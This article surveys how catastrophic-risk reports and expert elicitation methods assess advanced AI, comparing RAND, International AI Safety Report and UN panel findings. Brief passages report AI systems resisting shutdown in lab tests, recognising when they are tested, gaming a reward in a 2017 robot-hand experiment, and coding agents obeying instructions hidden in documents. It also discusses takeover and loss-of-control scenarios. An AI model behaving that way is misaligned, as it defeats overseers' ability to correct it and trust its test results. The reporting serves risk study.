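# How experts assess the risks and benefits of advanced AI in catastrophic-risk reports

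## What is a catastrophic-risk report, and what counts as a catastrophe?

A catastrophic-risk report is a study of events that could kill millions of people or set back civilisation as a whole. Governments, research institutes and forecasting groups publish these reports, which have long covered nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and severe climate change, and have recently added advanced AI. In December 2022 the United States enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress on such dangers every ten years. Congress listed threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies" alongside the older hazards, and the researchers who made the first assessment counted AI among those technologies.

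Readers can rarely compare probabilities of catastrophe from different reports, because the authors define the word differently. Some count a million deaths as a catastrophe, while others set the threshold at about 800 million. The authors also differ in whom they ask, and some don't ask anyone.

### Three kinds of document

An evidence synthesis gathers existing research and judges what conclusions it supports. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) is a synthesis written at RAND, a US research institute, to meet the requirement in the 2022 Act. The researchers searched databases by keyword, read the unclassified literature on six hazards, and summarised each hazard's causes, likelihood and consequences, and how it would probably change over the next decade. The Act calls for estimates only where they are feasible and credible, so a synthesis can omit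 probabilities, and this one gives none for AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis that covers only AI, written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

Surveys and expert panels measure what people believe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Other researchers survey AI scientists once, or survey the same people repeatedly to see who changes their mind and why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario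 Analysis* (2026) reviews all these designs.

In a forecasting exercise, people give probabilities for events that the organisers have defined precisely enough to check later. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year series of these exercises, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it announced in *Introducing LEAP*. In the ninth wave, held in May and June 2026 and published as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models, and the question covered only restrictions on initial release.

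The kinds overlap in practice. Saeri and colleagues also asked for probabilities, LEAP is a panel, and Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Still, a forecast in the strict sense can be checked on a known date, which is much harder to do with an expert's rating of the chance of "global democratic collapse", one of the harms on the Delphi study's scale.

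### Catastrophic, existential and near-term

Global catastrophic risk is the broadest of the terms. Its legal definition, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" and sets no numerical threshold.

Existential risk is the most severe kind of catastrophic risk. In the Act it means only human extinction, but most writers use the term more broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work set off much of the academic research on the subject, included any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord follows him. Under their definition, but not the Act's, a world permanently locked under a totalitarian regime is an existential catastrophe even if billions of people are still alive. Definitions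 of extinction also vary, and some research counts humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

Willis and colleagues connect the two terms through the collapse of civilisation, by which they mean a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, usually with mass death and economic decline. Humanity might recover, but it might not if, for example, the survivors could no longer deflect an asteroid or had inherited nuclear materials and pathogens with no working state to guard them. They also allow for slow catastrophes, such as one in which people build AI into critical infrastructure over many years while the harms accumulate.

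Near-term harm is harm from AI that is already happening or that experts expect within about five years. Common examples are fraud with faked voices and images, discriminatory decisions and breaches of privacy. The term refers only to timing, so a harm can be both near-term and catastrophic. The Delphi study is entirely about such harms, since its experts judged the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030.

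### Where the authors draw the line

Several authors have tried to propose the numerical threshold that Congress left out. In 2022, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) published Cernev's *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, which sets the threshold at more than 10 million deaths or more than 10 trillion dollars in damage. The ocean-research centre OA-ICC called this the United Nations' definition in *The future of global catastrophic risk events from climate change* (2022), but that overstates its status, because UNDRR lists the work only as a "contributing paper". The figures predate Cernev's paper. According to *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote in 2008 that 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage would qualify as a catastrophe and that 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars would not, leaving the range in between vague.

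OA-ICC counts four global catastrophes by this measure since 1900: the two world wars, the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 and COVID-19. Willis and colleagues add famines and totalitarian governments to the list. They also point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet nobody means these when they talk about global catastrophe. The definition therefore seems to be meant for new and sudden events, but reading it that way excludes gradual damage, such as that from climate change. It also leaves out harms that aren't measured in deaths or dollars, such as the loss of stable government. Willis and colleagues keep the threshold, but only alongside other measures.

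Forecasters often use a much higher threshold. In LEAP's ninth wave, a global catastrophe must kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or roughly 800 million people today. The deadliest of OA-ICC's four events killed under 3% of the people then alive. LEAP's survey also defines a "major harm event", with a much lower threshold of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

Saeri and colleagues' definition falls between the two. Their top level of severity, "catastrophic", covers more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks on their list already cost more than that every year.

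Suppose criminals use AI tools to break into payment and hospital systems in several countries. The attack costs 150 billion dollars, about seven times the cybercrime losses the FBI recorded for 2025, and 200 patients die.

| Definition | What counts | Does the attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, in the U.S. Code | Events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" | Probably not |
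| Cernev's paper for UNDRR | More than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage | No |
| Global catastrophe, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | No |
| "Catastrophic" severity, Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | Yes, on cost |
| Major harm event, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Yes, on deaths and on cost |

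The attack would need 50,000 times as many deaths or nearly 70 times the cost to meet Cernev's threshold. The 10% definition doesn't include cost. On the Delphi scale, the deaths alone would make the attack "severe", one level below the top, but its cost makes it "catastrophic". If it had cost 50 billion dollars, it would have fallen between two levels of the financial scale, because "severe" losses stop at 10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at 100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which they created by raising the threshold for catastrophic losses.

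The answer under the Act is less clear than the table suggests. Congress also defined a "catastrophic incident", which can be a disaster with extraordinary damage and a lasting national effect, and "global catastrophic and existential threats", which include threats that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. A lawyer could argue that the attack meets either definition while agreeing that it did not set back civilisation.

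The ratio of money to deaths varies widely between the thresholds. It is 1 million dollars per death in Cernev's definition, 100,000 dollars on the Delphi scale, and 2 billion dollars for the major harm event. These ratios are probably by-products of round numbers rather than intended valuations, but they affect what a forecast is about. When the money threshold is low relative to the death threshold, most of the ways to reach "catastrophe" will be financial. Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. For example, a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also asked how much harm each risk would do over five years, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event, so an expert could reasonably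 have reached 100 billion dollars by adding up many ordinary frauds. A 15% chance of "catastrophe" on such a scale, though serious, therefore doesn't mean a 15% chance of a million deaths.

### How AI could cause the harm

Most recent reports are about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and software agents. They mostly leave out narrow AI, such as programs that only play chess or rank search results. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks from general-purpose AI into three categories by how the harm comes about.

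- **Malicious use.** Someone uses AI to cause harm on purpose, through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunction.** The system fails to do what its developer or user intended. Invented facts and faulty code belong here, and so does loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- **Systemic risk.** The harm comes from the way widespread use of AI changes work, habits and institutions. No one need misuse the system, and it need not break. Bengio and colleagues cover lost jobs and the weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

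The categories group risks by cause, regardless of size. Malfunction includes both a wrong answer about a train time and a permanent loss of human control. The imagined attack is malicious use because criminals chose to launch it. If a company's own AI agent had brought down the same systems by mistake, with the same losses, it would be a malfunction. Some cases are hard to place in a single category. Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that human control fades. This has at least as much in common with the systemic risks as with a faulty program.

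Officials use "systemic risk" in two other senses. In the European Union's AI Act, it means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whatever the mechanism, so an AI-designed pathogen could count as a systemic risk under the Act but as a malicious-use risk for Bengio and colleagues. The US Department of Homeland Security uses the term for failures that spread from one part of a connected system to the rest, as in a banking crisis.

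Reports also differ in which harms they cover. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which were in the 2025 edition. Saeri and colleagues included discrimination, privacy and the environment among their 24 risks.

### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers, who design and train AI systems, have been surveyed about the future of AI more often than any other group. They know what current models can do, how developers improve them and which technical obstacles remain. But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on things their expertise does not cover, such as how a pathogen spreads or how a government behaves in a crisis.

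Risk and policy specialists, who study how harm happens and who could prevent it, made up much of the Delphi panel. Panel members needed either two years in a relevant post, such as one at an AI laboratory, government agency or think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so each severity estimate comes from between 34 and 163 of the 272 members.

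Economists know how earlier technologies changed wages, employment and growth. Their disagreements about AI are partly about economics and partly about engineering. Bengio and colleagues trace many of them to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can. Economists have no special authority on that question and have to rely on sources outside economics to form a view.

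Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They are good at turning scattered evidence into a probability, but most have no technical background in AI. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists instead because distinguishing between 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalists lack, and they accepted that the resulting probabilities might be less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both groups and the general public. Its experts, 339 according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), come from industry, academia and policy, so the "median expert" in its results is the midpoint of a mixed group.

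## What do government-backed assessments conclude about AI?

Three large assessments of AI's risks have government backing. Willis and colleagues wrote theirs at RAND in 2024 for the US Department of Homeland Security. Bengio and colleagues write the *International AI Safety Report*, whose two editions came out in 2025 and 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* appeared in July 2026. Governments asked for all this work, but each document carries a disclaimer that they do not have to agree with it.

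All three groups think AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but none of their summaries gives a probability for one. They seem furthest apart on loss of control. The RAND researchers found no compelling evidence that AI could take over from humanity within 30 years, while the UN panel warned that nobody has a reliable way to keep highly autonomous systems under control. Both statements can be true, and they differ partly because they were made two years apart and partly because the groups treat missing evidence differently.

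### How RAND compared six hazards

Willis and colleagues described hazards as different as eruptions, war and AI in the same terms. For each hazard, they asked what processes could cause a catastrophe, what would follow, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. They sorted the consequences into four kinds. Mortality is the rough number of deaths within a few years, on a scale from "millions or fewer" to billions. Ecosystem instability is damage to the natural systems that people depend on. Societal instability covers economic losses and failures of government. Reduced human capability, an idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, means a loss of health, of ties to other people or of control over one's surroundings. They acknowledge that this last kind is the hardest to define, and they don't try to measure it precisely.

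Some catastrophes would not show up in a death toll, and this matters more for AI than for asteroids. If people gradually handed every important decision to machines, humans might lose almost all their capability even if almost no one died.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear geological evidence, with gaps in the record | Constant |
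| Asteroids and comets | One object about 3 km wide in about 10 million years | Craters and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
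| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | "Increasing", or too uncertain to judge |

Geologists can estimate how often supereruptions and large impacts happen by counting old eruptions and craters. The rates in the table imply a chance of about 0.2% for a supereruption and about three in a million for a large impact over the 30 years that Congress asked about. Long experience helps less when a hazard depends on human decisions. States have had nuclear weapons for eight decades, yet estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century still cover almost the whole range from zero to one.

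The last cell of the table contains a contradiction from Willis and colleagues' text. In their summary, they write that uncertainties about AI make it hard to judge how its risk is changing. But in their chapter on AI they expect the risk to keep growing, and in their final chapter they list it as "Increasing". They probably mean that they expect growth but can't say how much.

### AI as an amplifier of other dangers

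Unlike the other five hazards, AI has no physical force of its own and can cause a catastrophe only through something else, such as a weapon, a pathogen, a power grid or a person's decision. Willis and colleagues therefore compare AI to "pouring gas on a fire" and treat it mainly as an amplifier of existing dangers, most of them human-made.

The chapter describes two ways AI could lead to disaster. Someone might deliberately use AI to cause one, or an AI system with influence over something important might act against its users' goals. Much of the chapter explains why the second is hard to prevent. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on a substitute goal that is easier to measure. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues rewarded a robot hand whenever a human observer judged that it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between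 the ball and the camera, which looked like a grab and earned the same reward.

Systems also fail in conditions their training did not prepare them for. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial-analysis programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Willis and colleagues attribute this gap to training data made up mostly of lighter-skinned faces. An attacker can also cause such failures on purpose. Other researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a driverless car's vision system no longer recognised it. People may not notice these errors because it is hard to see how the systems work, and retraining can hide a fault without removing it.

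The chapter then describes how these failures could lead to particular hazards. Willis and colleagues think the least likely route to nuclear war is a badly designed system launching a weapon that nobody meant to use. They consider it much more likely that a human would still give the order, but for bad reasons. For example, a leader might retaliate after a warning system wrongly reports an incoming strike, or a government might gamble on striking first because it trusts its sensors and AI to find all of an enemy's missiles.

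On pandemics, the concern in government-backed assessments is that AI will give more people access to specialist knowledge. Their best-known example comes from chemistry. In 2022, researchers took a model built to discover medicines, rewarded it for toxicity instead of safety, and obtained designs for possible new chemical weapons. They said that anyone with a computer, free software and some coding skill could repeat the work, but that somebody would still have to make the molecules, which is a separate and difficult step.

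The other routes are slower or less certain. A system told to maximise harvests might speed up deforestation if its designers gave forests no value. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost Knight Capital 440 million dollars in one day, and more capable systems could fail faster than people can intervene. Willis and colleagues argue that the spread of such a failure would depend more on how fragile and connected the surrounding systems are than on any revolutionary ability in the AI. Overall, they found too little evidence to conclude that AI's effect on existing dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

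Their advice on preparation doesn't fit this account well. They mark "response and recovery" as not applicable to AI because they consider the routes to disaster too poorly defined to plan for. That label makes sense only for a disaster that AI causes by itself. If AI does most of its damage through wars and pandemics, the measures they recommend for those hazards, such as stockpiling food and developing medicines faster, would help whether or not AI was involved.

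### Why RAND did not centre on probabilities

Willis and colleagues decided that an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would be neither feasible nor credible, the two conditions that Congress had set. No AI catastrophe has happened, so analysts have no past cases to count, and no tested theory links a system's abilities to the harm it might do. Expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' judgements, can sometimes fill such a gap. Willis and colleagues doubted that it would work for a risk this new, and expected to have low confidence in a figure from any source for the foreseeable future. They cite surveys in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 2% to 5% for an extremely bad outcome, but only as a sign of what the field believes.

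They also objected to the comparisons that probabilities invite. Researchers estimate the rate of supereruptions from layers of ash, whereas percentages for AI come from questionnaires, yet the two would look like the same sort of number on a chart. They wrote that a focus on probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

Both objections rest on the idea of deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A gambler who knows the chance of each face of a die, but not how it will land, faces only ordinary uncertainty. Nobody has a credible probability for global nuclear war, so nobody can calculate how much AI raises it, and AI brings new points of failure that make the calculation even harder.

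Willis and colleagues instead wrote storylines that trace each hazard from cause to consequence. In the false nuclear warning storyline, a sensor picks up something odd, an AI system classifies it as a missile, an officer believes the system, and a leader orders a strike. Each step has its own evidence and remedy, which a single probability for the whole chain would not show. For example, the officer's mistake is fairly well understood because psychologists have studied for decades how pilots and other operators come to rely too heavily on automated systems, and a second independent sensor could prevent it.

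The choice also reflects a dispute about ethics. A utilitarian who counts trillions of possible future people will treat even a tiny chance of extinction as more important than almost any present problem, because the probability multiplied by the loss is still enormous. People who give more weight to justice or to existing communities may put present harms first. Willis and colleagues wanted a framework that both groups could accept.

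However, a budget official can't use storylines to decide whether the next million dollars should go to AI or to pandemics, and verbal judgements can hide a disagreement that numbers would expose. If the RAND researchers had been required to forecast the trend in AI risk as a number, they would probably have noticed that they had described it in two different ways. They also made a forecast when they found "no compelling evidence" that something could happen within 30 years, but nobody can score it.

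### Net risk

Net risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the benefits of its source and the measures taken to reduce it. Willis and colleagues apply the concept to AI, climate change and pandemics. The concept is of little use for asteroids and supervolcanoes because they bring no benefits.

AI could help scientists detect asteroids, develop vaccines and limit climate change, so a policy that slowed it down might reduce one danger and leave others larger. For example, the same advance might help a terrorist design a pathogen and help a laboratory find a vaccine sooner. The net effect on pandemic risk depends on how much the advance helps each of them, how quickly the vaccine reaches people, and how well safeguards keep the terrorist from using the system.

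Willis and colleagues describe both the benefits and the harms of AI but don't determine which are larger. They had no figures for either, and their four kinds of consequence have no common unit, so they could not have said how many avoided deaths would make up for a given loss of human control. As they use it, net risk is only a reminder to officials to consider benefits as well as harms.

### The 30-year judgement on an AI takeover

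Willis and colleagues discuss an AI takeover separately from AI's effects on other hazards. In this scenario, AI becomes far more capable than people, by design or by improving itself, and takes power and resources from them to pursue its own goals. They call the likelihood over 100 years unknowable. For the next 30 years, they found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur". They say it was unclear how a catastrophe would follow even if people lost control of such a system, and they describe the existing hypotheses as thought exercises without empirical support.

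The judgement had weak support even then. Willis and colleagues cite two works for it. One is an article about whether AI could be conscious, but a system would not need to be conscious to take control. In the other, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that apparently sudden jumps in language models' abilities come from the way researchers measure them. That may make surprises less likely, but gradual progress can also lead to very capable systems.

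The assessment's judgement is also based on the AI of its time. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* announced the assessment as new on 31 October 2024, so its evidence is now more than two years old. The assessment could still describe existing systems as "narrow", with outputs in a single domain. By mid-2026, according to the United Nations panel, the best models answered about 95% of the questions on a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023. The top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

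High test scores alone would not make a takeover more plausible, but other changes are more directly relevant. AI agents now browse the web, run code, direct other agents and operate whole computers with little supervision. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which matters because Willis and colleagues describe self-improvement as one route to takeover. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good result on a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2024.

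Researchers have watched AI systems resist control, so the worry about a takeover no longer rests on thought experiments alone, although this evidence does not show that one will happen. The other half of the RAND objection remains stronger, because accounts of how a loss of control would lead to mass death or the collapse of society still rest largely on theory and scenarios.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

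The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The UK government published an interim version, then released the first full edition in January 2025, before a summit in France. The second edition came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

More than 30 people write the report, with Bengio as chair. Specialists review early drafts, and the team then sends a combined draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel's published list includes China, India and the European Union, but not the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The senior advisers hold very different views. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while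 Arvind Narayanan has argued that it is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly.

Bengio and colleagues decide which reviewers' comments to accept, so governments have less power over the report than over the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which they approve line by line. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the draft. They could therefore comment on an assessment of their own products, but they had no veto either. The report makes no policy recommendations.

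Bengio and colleagues organise the work around what they call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to gather. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious damage. The second edition has a narrower scope because they thought the dilemma was sharpest for "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. They did not find that the harms they dropped, such as bias and environmental damage, had shrunk, but left them to others, including the UN panel.

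The second edition is also more specific about the future than the first. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, developed four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute also helped produce forecasts. The forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, so this edition still contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

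### Where the experts agree and disagree

Bengio and colleagues state that current AI systems lack the abilities to cause loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. In the 2025 edition of their report, they reported that some experts thought loss of control within several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. They count an event as loss of control only if nobody has a clear way to regain control. The UN panel warns that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy, but it is referring to losing control of one or more agents, which could include a failure that engineers fix within hours.

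On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. It remains hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back. Willis and colleagues raised the same doubt in 2024. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

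The developers took precautions because they could not rule out serious harm, while Willis and colleagues treated takeover as a remote danger because they did not find the evidence for harm compelling. When evidence is scarce, the conclusion depends on whether harm has to be proven or ruled out, so two experts could agree on every fact about a risk and still give a government opposite impressions of it.

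The evidence on cyberattacks is better. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The United Nations panel thinks this depends partly on whether defenders, especially those who run critical infrastructure, adopt AI quickly enough. It also points out that AI agents are targets. When attackers hid instructions in documents that coding agents read, widely used agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

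The pace of progress affects all these judgements, since each is about systems that don't exist yet. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. In July 2026 the United Nations panel wrote that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating. It cited the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests and had been rising by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. The length of software task that leading agents can complete had been doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before. These figures are evidence against a slowdown having already begun, though they can't show what will happen by 2030.

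### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve as individuals, not on behalf of governments. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Members are supposed to record where scientists agree and disagree without telling governments what to do. The panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" among the members, and no member has to endorse every point.

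The United Nations panel warns above all that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and that this gap could lead to catastrophe. It expects advanced systems to help unskilled people commit fraud, attack computer networks and misuse biotechnology. It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It also warns that a few firms and countries control the most capable systems, which could help authoritarian leaders seize or keep power.

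The panel's report gives as much attention to harms that have already happened. In 11 countries of the global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualised fakes. The panel also discusses discrimination, privacy, and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' suicidal thoughts. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covers these and other subjects briefly or not at all, so the two documents complement each other.

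The United Nations panel discusses the evidence dilemma in more detail, explaining why the evidence is late. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Independent testing would help with this, but few countries have the staff or computing power to do it. A model may also have memorised the answers to a published test, and many older tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

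The agreement between the panel and Bengio and colleagues is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two groups overlap. Bengio leads both, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. RAND was among the organisations that reviewed the report's second edition. The United Nations (2026) plans to publish the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. According to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, the panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

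### How much space each gives to benefits

Willis and colleagues devote a few sentences of a 16-page chapter to AI's general benefits, and mention elsewhere how AI might reduce particular hazards. Bengio and colleagues mention benefits for healthcare, research and education in one paragraph of their summary, and argue that badly managed risks would hold these benefits back. They then cover risks in about 50 pages and risk management in another 50, with no section on benefits.

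The United Nations panel goes much further. Its report includes "opportunities" in the subtitle, reviews uses of AI in science, health, education and agriculture, and examines what makes them succeed. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands from preventable blindness, but only because an existing care network made sure patients received treatment.

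The assessments differ mostly because their assignments did. Congress asked about catastrophes, the governments at Bletchley Park asked about safety, and the UN panel had to cover opportunities as well as risks. The first two documents therefore don't show that experts expect little good from AI. Even the UN panel, which had the widest remit, doesn't weigh AI's benefits against its catastrophic risks, so none of the three assessments contains an estimate of AI's net risk.

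## How are experts' judgements collected and combined?

None of the government-backed assessments gives a probability of an AI catastrophe, so the figures in circulation come from researchers who asked people for estimates. Those researchers had to decide how to ask and how to combine dozens or hundreds of answers into one number. The same five answers can produce 2%, 3% or 13% depending on the rule used to combine them, and the main studies of AI risk do not all use the same rule.

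### The one-off survey

The simplest method is to send a questionnaire to a list of people and summarise the replies. Everyone answers in private, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague, and in a large sample individual quirks partly cancel out. Most surveys of AI experts before 2025 were sent to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning and computer-science conferences.

The biggest remaining problem with one-off surveys is that the people who reply may differ from those who don't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites a 2014 survey in which people working on the theory of AI were both more likely to respond and more likely to worry about its harmful effects, which makes the field look more worried than it is. Respondents also can't ask what a vague phrase means, so two people who expect the same future may give different answers. If they get a flat fee or none,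 they lose nothing by guessing hurriedly or by describing what they would like to happen. Because the survey happens only once, it can't show whether anyone later changed their mind.

### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, the survey is followed by at least one more round. Saeri and colleagues gave each expert 100 points per risk to divide between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 5 points on "catastrophic" meant giving that outcome a 5% chance by 2030. Each expert did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

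A month later the experts saw histograms of the whole panel's answers, their colleagues' anonymous written reasons, and summaries of those reasons. They could then revise their points. The organisers repeated the process a month after that, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Each new form already contained the expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

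Anonymity is meant to reduce deference to high-status colleagues, and exchanging reasons should clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions. But experts still see a histogram of the group's answers, and someone whose answer is far from the peak may move towards it without having learned anything.

Delphi also does little about selection bias. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. They acknowledge that volunteers for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that people who rate only their own specialities may be particularly worried about those. More rounds can't correct for this, since everyone in the later rounds comes from the original sample.

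The method also does not always produce agreement. For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, Saeri and colleagues counted the panel as agreed if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. They set no such test for the probabilities, where the experts still disagreed most about how many points to assign to the catastrophic end.

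### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Researchers in Australia developed it after the government asked for help with judgements about biosecurity, and later refined it in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend a varied group of 10 to 20 people and say that age, publications and professional standing are poor guides to who will judge well.

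The experts first investigate the questions on their own and submit private estimates. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers under codenames and leads a discussion, asking, for instance, what would have to happen for the true value to be very high. The discussion is meant to share evidence and settle what the question means, and the experts don't have to agree. They then make second private estimates, which an analyst combines mathematically. The discussion is the main addition to a standard Delphi, in which experts only read one another's comments.

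For quantities, the protocol has a question in four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The organisers ask about the extremes first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it, and because this order makes experts think about the evidence for unusual outcomes. For questions about the probability of a single event, the organisers drop the last step, because few people can say how confident they are in their own probability estimates.

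Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst stretches or shrinks their ranges to a common one, usually 80% or 90%. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and target confidence S, the new limits are:

Lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

Upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert expects 20 serious cyberattacks on power grids next year and is 60% confident that the number will be between 10 and 40. The analyst then adjusts the range to 80% confidence, which widens it to about 7 to 47. Participants often ask why they have to state a confidence level if the analyst is going to change it. They are asked to because, in an earlier experiment, people were less overconfident when they had to choose the level themselves.

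Hemming and colleagues give an example from the Great Barrier Reef, where a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. In the first round every expert but one answered 0.5 or less, but the exception raised the group's mean to 10.16, which would have been the final result in a one-off survey. After the discussion three people changed their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

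Discussion can also make estimates worse, since a fluent speaker can talk a group out of a correct minority view. Having experts make their second estimates privately reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. With so few experts, the result also depends heavily on whom the organisers invite. Some AI researchers have adopted the protocol despite these limitations. For example, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to put numbers on the steps of a cyberattack.

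### The forecasting tournament

In a tournament, organisers collect probabilities for precisely defined events, score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, and reward the best. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants could earn rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

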